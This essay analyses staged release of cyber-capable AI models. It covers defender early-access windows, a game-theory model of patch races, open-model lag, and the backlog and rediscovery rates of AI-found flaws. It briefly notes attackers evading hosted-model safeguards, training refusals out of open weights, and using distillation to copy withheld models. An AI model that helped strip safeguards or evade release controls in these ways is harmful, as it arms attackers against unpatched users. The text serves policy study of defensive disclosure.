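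Five months is a reasonable estimate of open models' lag in writing exploits, but the lag was longer for other abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests to put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If that lag continued, an open model would match Mythos Preview on the whole index in October or November. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open model had done better in Irregular's tests, but the leading closed models were still ahead.

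The lag was therefore plausibly between just under five months and seven or more, depending on what counts as comparable. AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months was about right, although AISI had warned that the estimate was not a prediction of when open models would match the unusually large jump from Mythos Preview. One case is weak evidence of how long the next lag will be. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025, so the lag seems to have been shrinking.

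The most capable attackers may also have had better models than public release dates suggest. Z.ai could use GLM-5.3 before it published anything, and a government might have a strong model that it never announces. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made this point about China in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, calling it arrogant to assume that Americans have the best models.

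Withholding a model may itself lengthen the lag. Developers can train a new model on a better one's answers, a technique called distillation. The security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have made GLM-5.2 this way, using the public models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits, presumably because a model's safeguards keep that skill out of its answers. None of this proves that rivals use distillation, but if they do, limiting access to Mythos Preview kept its answers from them as well as from attackers.

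### Moonshot removes attack material from training

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it on October 23. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

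This method still has some effect after the weights are public. A user can easily train a model to stop refusing, but teaching it something it never learned takes suitable data and more work. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, twelve days after the release, and needed no promise about who would use them.

The drawback is that the model lost fewer than 10 points while gaining far more from general progress, so it was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3 had been in July. Much of the skill evidently comes from general training in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic had said of Mythos Preview. A developer therefore can't remove all of it without making the model worse at programming. Removing attack material also means less help for defenders who need an exploit to test a patch. Moonshot's choice slows the spread of the ability a little but gives defenders no head start, which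 would have required a separate early-access period.

### OpenAI's vetted models and the missing common date

Closed rivals reached Mythos Preview's level much sooner than open ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month. It passed 71.4 percent of the hardest tasks in one set of British government tests, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was weaker at exploits, scoring 40.7 percent on CAISI's ExploitBench test, compared with 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

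OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview. It gave vetted defenders a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and ran a program called Daybreak with aims similar to Glasswing's. In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and loosened its restrictions further. Axios reported that the updated version beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

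GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger than some skeptics thought. It was public only with its safeguards on, and its weakness was writing exploits, Mythos Preview's main strength. Epoch AI notes that these skeptics considered the two models equal on a range of tests.

There is no sign that the companies agreed on a common date for releasing this kind of capability to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Z.ai chose its own two-week delay in August. Software vendors can exclude a company that publishes early from the next embargo, but AI developers can't penalize one another this way. A company that releases first gains customers, and it doesn't need its rivals' cooperation to build its next model. An agreement between competitors about when to sell their products might also break antitrust law, unless a government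 organized or approved it. Such an agreement would do little good without the Chinese developers, because theirs are the models that can't be withdrawn after release.

The lack of coordination did help in one way, because defenders approved by both companies had a second model to use when the US government took Mythos 5 away.

### Three interventions by the US government

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order created no licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government's other actions that summer amounted to one in practice.

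By itself, the order changed little about who could use a model. If a developer gives the government a copy a month early and still releases the model on the planned date, nobody else has to wait longer. Government testers can look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and agencies can start checking their own systems. But a hospital or an open-source maintainer gets no head start unless somebody shares the results. If the developer postpones the release for the tests, both attackers and other defenders wait longer.

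The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026), it used export controls to prohibit foreign nationals anywhere from using the models. Anthropic withdrew both completely, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign national, and restored them on July 1.

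The order hurt defenders more than attackers. Fable 5's safeguards already restricted its use for hacking, so the order mattered only to attackers who had found a way around those safeguards. Defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 lost their best tool. The organizations that had joined Glasswing ten days earlier had barely had time to start.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the fourth day of the shutdown. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that the government was worrying about the wrong model. Attackers could now use a capable model without any company monitoring them, just as defenders had lost a better one. GLM-5.2 earned less than half as many points on ExploitBench as even Mythos Preview, but for 15 days anyone could download it while no approved defender could use Anthropic's best model.

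On June 22 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The next day the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's models. Stamos told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans for cutting one another off.

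In the third case, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. This resembled an ordinary embargo more than the Commerce order did, because a small group got access before others. Defenders outside the group had to wait, as attackers did, but nobody lost a tool they were already using to fix their software.

### Should a government hold the window?

A government could solve some problems that developers can't. It could require all American developers to follow the same schedule, so that a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a less cautious one. Unlike a developer, it doesn't profit from an early release. Officials who know about a model in advance can warn power companies and hospitals, which the US government had no chance to do before Spectre and Meltdown became public. And if the safeguards on a hosted model fail, a government can order the model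 offline even when the developer disagrees.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), published on the day Anthropic's models came back, argues against restricting closed models because the restrictions mostly affect defenders. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse and block them, and open models are only a few months behind. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He wants developers to offer cyber capabilities widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

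Saxe is right that a defender loses more than a determined attacker when a monitored model disappears. His argument from numbers is weaker, because although defenders outnumber attackers, they don't all work on the software that needs fixing. He also says that AI tools for tricking people have been available for years without transforming attacks. That is somewhat reassuring, but writing deceptive messages was never as hard for criminals as writing browser exploits.

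A government's intelligence agencies may also want to use flaws that its cybersecurity agency wants fixed, and a month of exclusive access to a powerful model would help with both. This makes it harder for companies to have the confidence in governments that Art Manion called for in 2018, and secrecy makes it harder still. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still declining to explain the voluntary framework in November. Foreign defenders have even less reason for confidence, since the June 12 order excluded them by nationality, regardless of what they used the model for.

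The GPT-5.6 request is easier to defend than the Commerce order. A limited first release with published criteria and an end date would let defenders plan and give the government time to test. Suddenly withdrawing a model from people using it to repair critical systems makes sense only if officials have evidence that it helps attackers more than defenders, and no such evidence is public.

Neither approach applies to a developer in Beijing. Axios reported that by August the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open-weight models too. Lambert and Xu had warned in June against a ban on open-source AI, which they consider safe and good for the economy. They seem overconfident about safety after GLM-5.3, but an American ban in the autumn would not have kept that model from attackers, who already had copies. It would have stopped law-abiding American companies from using it, including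 any in Hugging Face's position.

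## A game-theory model of giving defenders a model first

Anthropic ended its early-access window once it judged its safeguards strong enough, and Z.ai took two weeks to test its own. Neither company based the timing on how long defenders need. Economists have studied that question for single flaws since the early 2000s, and in July 2026 Landolt and colleagues extended this work to whole AI models. They concluded that a laboratory should usually give defenders a new model first, and that the head start for Mythos Preview should have lasted months. Early access beats immediate release in their game-theory model, but the best length depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

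### The best deadline for a single flaw

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled how a vendor decides when to release a patch after a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, sets a disclosure deadline. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm to its customers, so without a deadline it patches later than would be best overall. A deadline increases the vendor's losses from a late patch, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

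An invented example shows why the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite. Suppose that writing a patch in t days costs the vendor $2.5 million divided by t, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, attackers who have found it independently cost customers $1,000 a day. If the flaw becomes public before it is patched, those losses rise to $16,000 a day. The vendor bears a quarter of the losses and patches on the day that minimizes its own total cost.

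| Deadline | Day of the patch | Cost of the patch | Total losses from attacks | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Immediate publication | 25 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| 50 days | 50 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Immediate publication makes the vendor hurry, but every attacker knows about the flaw during the 25 days the vendor needs to fix it. With a 50-day deadline, the vendor finishes on the last day, because finishing earlier would cost more and finishing later would expose it to the higher losses. This deadline gives the lowest sum, though 40 or 60 days would be almost as good.

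If more frequent rediscovery raised the losses during secrecy from $1,000 to $4,000 a day, the best deadline would fall to 25 days. Project Zero and Anthropic gave a similar reason for shortening their deadlines. The example ignores the patch gap because it assumes customers are safe on the day the patch appears.

### Does finding flaws help at all?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether people should look for flaws at all. People look for flaws so that attackers have fewer to exploit. If that works, they should find fewer new flaws as a program ages, but his data couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery stays the same for years.

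In a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Rescorla (2004) explained that a flaw a well-meaning finder keeps secret leads to break-ins only if an attacker also finds it or someone else discloses it. Another participant replied that, in his experience, people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied this enough.

Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* found signs that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD were running out. In 2006 he and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and found that the decline was still there, though it started later and was slower than he had first thought. Rescorla's case for silence is also weaker now that people with similar AI tools report the same flaw within days of one another.

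### Users who don't update and attackers who can leave

In *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) model a vendor that chooses how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws. In their model, an update protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can study it to find a way into the other customers' machines.

In Canann's (2019) *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, the attacker also chooses between spending resources to search for an unknown flaw, using one that an update has just revealed, and giving up. Each user weighs the trouble of installing the update against the damage an attack would do, so people with little to lose don't install it.

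When searching for a flaw costs more than the attacker can expect to earn, the vendor should never release an update, because it would reveal a flaw at no cost to an attacker who would otherwise give up. When searching is cheap, the attacker will attack even without an update, so releasing one can help if enough people install it.

Even then it may not help. Canann works through a case with three users in which searching for flaws takes little effort but installing an update is a considerable nuisance. The users' combined payoff is 0.75 if the vendor says nothing about a flaw it has found, and zero if it releases the update. One user never installs the update, another installs it only some of the time, and the third goes to the trouble of installing it but gets no protection when the attacker searches for a different flaw.

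Canann thought unknown flaws were becoming more expensive to find. He cited figures from the security firm Symantec showing that only 27 percent of 140 groups behind targeted attacks had ever used an unknown flaw. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit more than 300,000 machines, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. He concluded that vendors should probably disclose less.

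AI models have since made it much easier to search for flaws, so under his model disclosure can again be the better policy. Landolt and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that if attackers will find a flaw with or without disclosure, choosing when to disclose it no longer protects anyone, and defenders can only get a head start by having a better AI model than the attackers.

### How the early-access model works

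In Landolt and colleagues' game, the laboratory moves first by committing to a window of W weeks, knowing how the other players will respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. A defender and an attacker then compete over one, two or three flaws for 48 weekly rounds, and the defender's loss equals the damage the attacker does.

The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it without having found the flaw. Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per week. The chance of success depends on which AI model that side has, except that releasing a tested patch always succeeds. After a failure, the side can try again the following week.

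| Step | Weekly chance with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a released patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

After a patch is released, the share of users who have installed it grows by 11 percentage points a week, so almost everyone has it after nine weeks. The damage from an attack equals 1 minus that share, so an attack four weeks after release does 0.56 units of damage, compared with 1 unit when nobody has the patch.

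The nine weeks come from an industry estimate that software companies take 63 days on average to fix a known flaw in their systems. Landolt and colleagues treat this average as the time by which everyone has the patch. That is too optimistic, because if users installed the patch at a steady pace and all finished within 63 days, the average would be about a month.

The laboratory can choose among three policies:

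- **Release to all:** both sides get Mythos Preview in the first week.
- **Defenders first:** the defender gets it in the first week and the attacker gets it W weeks later.
- **Full withholding:** both sides keep using Opus 4.6 for all 48 weeks.

It chooses the policy with the highest payoff, which is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 units for every week it keeps the model from the attacker. The defender's welfare is the damage from attacks, counted as a negative number, minus 0.05 units for each step the defender attempts.

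### The race for one flaw, worked by hand

If a step has a 31 percent chance of success each week, it takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps gives each side's average time to finish. When both sides have Mythos Preview:

- The attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks.
- The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks.

The defender is better at writing and testing patches than the attacker is at writing exploits, but it loses because it has more to do. An attacker that still has Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14), so the defender finishes first on average.

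Averages hide how much luck is involved. The same weekly chances also determine how often the attacker has a working exploit before the defender releases a patch:

| Policy | Attacker's average time | Defender's average time | Chance that the exploit comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release to all | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 69% |
| Defenders first, with a window that outlasts the race | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 45% |
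| Full withholding | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 58% |

The defender therefore usually loses the race without early access but wins it slightly more than half the time with it. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone is less bad for the defender than releasing it to everyone, because the model improves exploit writing more than it improves patching.

When users install patches slowly, it matters more whether the attacker is ready before the patch comes out. Suppose both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready after week 7, and the patch comes out in week 10. The attacker does three units of damage in weeks 8 to 10 and about four more while users install the patch, for a total of about seven. If the attacker is ready after week 12, more than a fifth of users are already safe, and the total damage is about 2.4 units.

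### What the full game adds

The full game includes luck, attacks built from patches, and players who adapt to each other. Landolt and colleagues solved it by working backward from the last week to find each side's best move in every situation.

They first gave both sides the same model, then upgraded both from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare improved only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

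When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. With two flaws, the best window for the laboratory was 24 weeks. Compared with release to everyone, this window improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 and cut attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

These figures also give a reason to end the window. Keeping the attacker behind permanently is worth 3.75 units. A 24-week window gains 93 percent of that and loses 1.2 units to delay. Another 24 weeks would lose another 1.2 units and gain at most 0.27.

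With one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks. A second flaw lengthens the window because the defender can still take only one step a week. It also lets the attacker study the patch for one flaw while the other is still unpatched. The share of exploits that start from a patch is at most 21 percent with one flaw and 54 percent with two.

To see how much the answer depends on the weekly chances, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of them for each new model and solved the one-flaw game each time:

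| New model | Previous model | Draws in which early access is best | Median window | Attacks averted compared with release to all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

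For Mythos Preview, the middle 80 percent of the draws put the best window between 9 and 15 weeks.

Early access wins so often because it leaves the defender's tools the same as under release to all and makes the attacker's worse for a while, which can't hurt the defender in this game. Its only disadvantage is the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and settled on 0.05, one of the values for which the best window is longer than zero but shorter than the whole game. A higher cost would give a shorter window, so the 12- and 24-week windows partly reflect that choice.

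### Glasswing's nine weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. That is at the bottom of the model's range for one flaw and well under half its best window for two flaws. In the model, the average defender would still have needed another week to release its first patch, and its users would have needed nine more weeks to install it.

But Fable 5 had safeguards, a factor that Landolt and colleagues leave for future work. If those safeguards held, the window as the researchers define it lasted until attackers could download a comparable model. Z.ai published one, GLM-5.3, at the end of August, about 21 weeks after the announcement.

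That is close to the model's recommended 24 weeks for two flaws. GLM-5.2, which attackers could download from June, was about as good as Opus 4.6, so the assumption that attackers were one generation behind fits that summer fairly well. But the similar length is probably luck. Landolt and colleagues say that their weeks correspond only roughly to real ones and that the model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

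### Estimates from a panel of language models

Nobody has measured the weekly chances, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results and other published evidence. The model answered in five different expert roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and the random draws reflect how much the five answers differed. Five answers from one model can easily share a mistake, so early access winning 95 percent of the draws doesn't mean it has a 95 percent chance of being the right policy.

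Small changes in the estimates can remove the defender's lead. The panel put Opus 4.6's chance of writing an exploit at 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the chance were one standard deviation higher, at 0.18, the attacker would need 10.1 weeks on average, about the same as a defender with Mythos Preview. Early access would still be much better for the defender than release to all.

Some of the estimated times also look far too long. In May, Sultan Alsawaf used Opus 4.6 to find and exploit a variant of the Linux flaw Fragnesia within about a day of its publication. In the game-theory model, an attacker with Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks for this work. Alsawaf was an expert and knew roughly where to look, but the same can be true of attackers. If Opus 4.6 is already good enough for them, keeping Mythos Preview from them achieves less. But early access helps defenders more if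 attackers are also much faster with Mythos Preview than the panel thought, so the overall effect of these errors is unclear.

The paper's introduction says that building an attack from a patch now takes hours, but the panel's estimates average 3.4 weeks with Mythos Preview and 5.9 weeks with Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues found that this estimate affected their results less than any of the others. That is partly because the game has weekly rounds. Even an attacker who always succeeds spends one week building the exploit and attacks in the next, by which time some users are safe.

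The results were most sensitive to how quickly the defender writes and tests patches. The panel assumed that a better model speeds up both. Where maintainers have little time to check reports and review fixes, Mythos Preview may help mainly with finding flaws. If only that step improves, the defender needs 11.8 weeks, slightly longer than an attacker with Opus 4.6, so early access at best lets the defender finish at about the same time as the attacker. Releasing the model to everyone would still be worse, because the attacker would finish almost five weeks earlier.

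### One defender, one laboratory and no leaks

The model's attacker never gives up and cares only about doing damage. Landolt and colleagues call this assumption conservative because it gives an upper limit on the harm. But it also exaggerates the benefit of preventing that harm, while the loss from delay stays the same. If real attacks did a third as much damage, a 24-week window would gain about 1.16 units and lose 1.2, so it would no longer be worthwhile, though a shorter one might be. Canann's attacker, who leaves when there is too little to gain, is more realistic.

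The game-theory model also assumes a single defender who always gets early access. A hospital or a volunteer outside a program like Glasswing keeps using the older AI model, as it would under full withholding, and so gets no head start on the software it maintains itself. If insiders protected only a third of what attackers could damage and nobody else benefited, a 24-week window would again roughly break even. Outsiders do benefit when insiders fix software that everyone uses, so the single-defender assumption overstates the benefit of early access most for custom software and neglected open-source projects.

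The game-theory model also assumes that the AI model does not leak. If an attacker gets the AI model on the first day, the defender has no head start and everyone still bears the downsides of the delay. The reported intrusion on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview shows that this is a strong assumption.

The model also assumes that there is only one laboratory, which favors early access, and long windows in particular. If a rival publishes a comparable model in week 10, keeping one's own from the public until week 24 adds 14 weeks of delay and protects almost nobody. The delay is also likely to cost more when customers can go to the rival.

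The laboratory in the model also counts all damage to the defender as its own loss. A real company bears only a small part of that damage, much like the vendor in Arora and colleagues' model, but it bears the full loss of revenue from a delayed release. Landolt and colleagues accept that a company may therefore choose a shorter window than society would want, and they suggest designing incentives to correct this.

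The effect of one simplification is harder to judge. The model assumes that each side can see exactly how far the other has got, so the defender knows which flaw the attacker is close to exploiting and can fix it first. Landolt and colleagues argue that this helps the defender under every policy and so doesn't affect the choice between policies. That is plausible with one flaw, but with several, a defender who knows which to fix first probably makes better use of a head start than a real defender would, so the assumption would somewhat favor early access.

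### Three flaws at most

The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws. Each flaw has 3 possible stages for the attacker, 5 for the defender and 49 possible patch dates, which makes up to 735 combinations. Two flaws have up to about 540,000 combinations and three have up to nearly 400 million, before counting the 48 weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore stop at three flaws and base their main result on two.

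The limit of one step a week becomes unrealistic long before that. In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. At four steps per flaw and one step a week, the defender in the model would need at least 1,084 weeks, or almost 21 years. A company with many engineers can work on hundreds of flaws at once, so it can fix far more during a window than the model allows. A volunteer with a few free hours a week may not finish even one step in that time, and a better AI model doesn't give that person more hours.

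## What changes when one release exposes thousands of flaws

The defender in Landolt and colleagues' game has at most three flaws to fix. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers. A slow maintainer or a small risk of rediscovery is a minor problem in a single embargo but a serious one when thousands of embargoes run at once.

### How long would the backlog take to clear?

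Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reports in Anthropic's public count rose from 1,596 to 5,087, or about 149 a week. The number of known patches rose from 97 to 629, or about 23 a week. On November 2, 4,458 reports still had no known patch. If Anthropic had sent no more reports after that day and maintainers had kept patching at the same pace, they would have needed nearly four years to finish.

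This overstates the danger, because the count misses some fixes and includes false alarms and duplicates. Suppose maintainers had fixed twice as many flaws as Anthropic knew about, and a third of the reports needed no fix. About 2,130 flaws would then remain, and at 45 patches a week maintainers could fix them in eleven months.

Many of the remaining flaws are also minor. By May 22, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported (75 of 530), but only 2 percent of the rest (22 of 1,066). Anthropic had sent roughly nine in ten of those less serious reports without a review, so some were probably false alarms.

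The estimate is too low in one respect, though, because it leaves out flaws that Anthropic had found but not yet reported. In May, Anthropic was still trying to report 827 confirmed serious flaws. Attackers with a good model could find those too, and the maintainers didn't know about them.

### What a longer window achieves

Suppose defenders start with N flaws, can fix c of them a week, and have W weeks before attackers get a comparable model. The share they will have fixed when the window closes is min(1, cW/N), meaning cW/N or 1, whichever is smaller. Here is that share for Anthropic's 5,087 reports, at the recorded pace and at five times that pace:

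| Length of window | 23 patches a week | 115 patches a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 weeks (from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5) | 4% | 20% |
| 21 weeks (until anyone could download GLM-5.3) | 9% | 47% |
| 24 weeks (Landolt and colleagues' best window for two flaws) | 11% | 54% |
| 52 weeks | 24% | 100% |

Doubling the repair capacity c raises the share as much as doubling the window W does. The main drawback of extra repair capacity is its cost, while a longer window keeps a useful model from the public and helps only if no rival releases a similar one in the meantime.

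The formula assumes that defenders know about all the flaws on the first day, but in practice they keep finding more. If 149 reports arrive every week and maintainers fix 23, they will have fixed about 15 percent of the reports whether the window lasts 9 weeks or 90.

It also works better for one project than for many, because a maintainer with time to spare usually can't fix another project's code. Suppose one project has 10 flaws and fixes two a week, while another has 100 and fixes one every two weeks. After nine weeks, the first has fixed all 10 and the second has fixed four or five, so together they have fixed about 13 percent of the total. Adding up their capacities would have predicted 20 percent. Anthropic's reports are unevenly spread across projects. The average is only seven or eight per project, but the cryptography library wolfSSL has 13 of the CVE identifiers on Anthropic's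 public list.

Money can buy some capacity to fix flaws. In June, OpenAI started a program called Patch the Planet, in which security engineers help open-source projects find and fix flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week, when the security firm freed dozens of its engineers from other work and gave them OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. They found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 other reports to 19 projects. Anthropic had counted 23 patches a week across hundreds of projects, so the engineers proposed nearly three times as many changes. This comparison overstates their capacity, because maintainers still had to accept the changes and few firms can keep up such an effort for long.

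AI models can also write the patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports on a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each. Like Copy Fail, each flaw would let a user with an ordinary account take control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI says maintainers are patching the flaws quickly, but somebody still has to check each patch. If each check takes four hours, checking all 948 would take one person about 95 weeks of full-time work, or a team of fifty about two weeks. The kernel has many paid developers and could probably find that team, but most of the other projects on Anthropic's list could not.

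### How many secrets survive 90 days?

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often flaws are rediscovered. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 exploits that a private group had kept for its own use. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as browsers and Android, and found that 15 to 20 percent had a second independent finder within a year.

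The estimates differ partly because the teams measured different things. RAND's figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his coauthors counted duplicates in popular software, where many people were looking.

If a share r of secrets is lost each year at a steady rate, the number lost from 1,000 in 90 days is 1,000 × (1 − (1 − r)^(90/365)). The last row of the table uses an invented, much higher rate for comparison.

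| Rate of rediscovery | Lost after 30 days | Lost after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7 percent a year (RAND) | 5 | 14 |
| 20 percent a year (top of Herr and coauthors' range) | 18 | 54 |
| 10 percent every 30 days (invented) | 100 | 271 |

If each undisclosed flaw has a 20 percent chance per year of becoming known, someone holding a single flaw has about a 5 percent chance of that happening within 90 days, and can reasonably treat it as bad luck. With 1,000 flaws, the holder should expect about four to become known each week and needs people ready to respond every week.

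Real losses are probably less steady than this, because easy flaws are found first. For Android, Herr et al. found that 20 percent of flaws had a second finder within 90 days and only slightly more within 120. At that rate, 200 of 1,000 secret flaws would have been rediscovered within 90 days even in 2017.

Rediscovery rates in 2026 are probably higher, because people who use the same few models tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic and Project Zero both think so, though neither has published a rate. In August the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the year's most serious flaws, a critical one in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one.

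More rediscovery is a reason for shorter deadlines only if maintainers can keep up. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, maintainers fix 200 a month, and rediscovery happens at the invented rate in the table. A finder who publishes everything on day 30 reveals 800 unfixed flaws to every attacker. Waiting until day 90 reduces that number to 400. Others will have found up to 271 of the 1,000 by then, but many of them will be researchers who report what they find. The early deadline helps users only if it makes maintainers much faster, or if users can use the warning to protect themselves before a patch exists.

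### How a model release differs from a published flaw

Ordinary embargoes end one at a time, because each flaw has its own deadline. When a developer releases a model without effective safeguards, attackers can use it from that day to search any software for flaws. Embargoed flaws then become easier to find at the same time, whether their maintainers learned about them yesterday or 80 days ago.

Attackers don't get a list of flaws, however. They have to pay for the search, discard false alarms and build exploits, so they uncover the flaws over months. They may also not have time to use every flaw they could exploit. In Mosk's data on Glasswing, attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, even though the companies had published more than twice as many. This is a good reason not to expect a catastrophe on release day. It is less reassuring for individual maintainers, because they can't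 know which flaws attackers will look for first, and an attacker who can spend a few thousand dollars on one good flaw in a popular program doesn't need the others.

A second difference is that a patch removes a flaw, but nothing removes a capability from a model once people have downloaded its parameters. They can keep using the model to find flaws in any software written later. The best reply is that developers can check their code with the same model before they ship it, which should leave little for an attacker to find. Brockman writes in *The Defender’s Window* that OpenAI has begun training models to write exceptionally secure code. He also hopes to use their mathematical skill for formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves as its specification requires.

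That may well happen with new software from careful companies, but it does little for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years. A careful search can also miss a lot. Mythos Preview found only one flaw in curl in the spring, but a single report from curl in October covered 24. The later finds may be due to better models, longer searches or newer code, but the spring search had not found everything.

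The third difference, which follows from this, is that each new model partly restarts the problem. A stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, as OpenAI saw in its Linux work. Suppose a new model appears every 12 weeks and finds another 1,000 flaws, while maintainers fix 23 a week. After 48 weeks and four models, they have fixed 1,104 of 4,000 flaws, leaving 2,896. They would need to fix about 83 a week to keep up.

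Each new model may find fewer flaws than the last, because the remaining ones are harder to find. But researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether software runs out of flaws, and nobody knows the answer for flaws that only future models can find. Defenders could also get every new model before attackers do, as they have with Anthropic's Mythos models, but even a permanent lead only helps if they finish enough repairs before the next model arrives.

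In one important way, models are easier to control than flaws. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it after release, while a finder can't take back a published flaw. The developer can also release the model's writing and programming skills to everyone while holding back its hacking skills. An embargo on a flaw doesn't allow this kind of partial release, because people who know enough to test for the flaw usually know enough to attack with it.

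This control lasts only until someone publishes the parameters of a comparable model, which happened less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. It can also hinder defenders in the meantime, as Hugging Face found when it needed help with a break-in. Still, a few months of control over the most dangerous uses is more than the finder of a flaw has once the flaw is published.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

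On October 21, the day the PHP patches came out, OpenAI proposed a process for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use the best available AI models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
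2. Organizations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, for example, and a security company might write rules that block malicious traffic.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA and two White House bodies, as well as international partners.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
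5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

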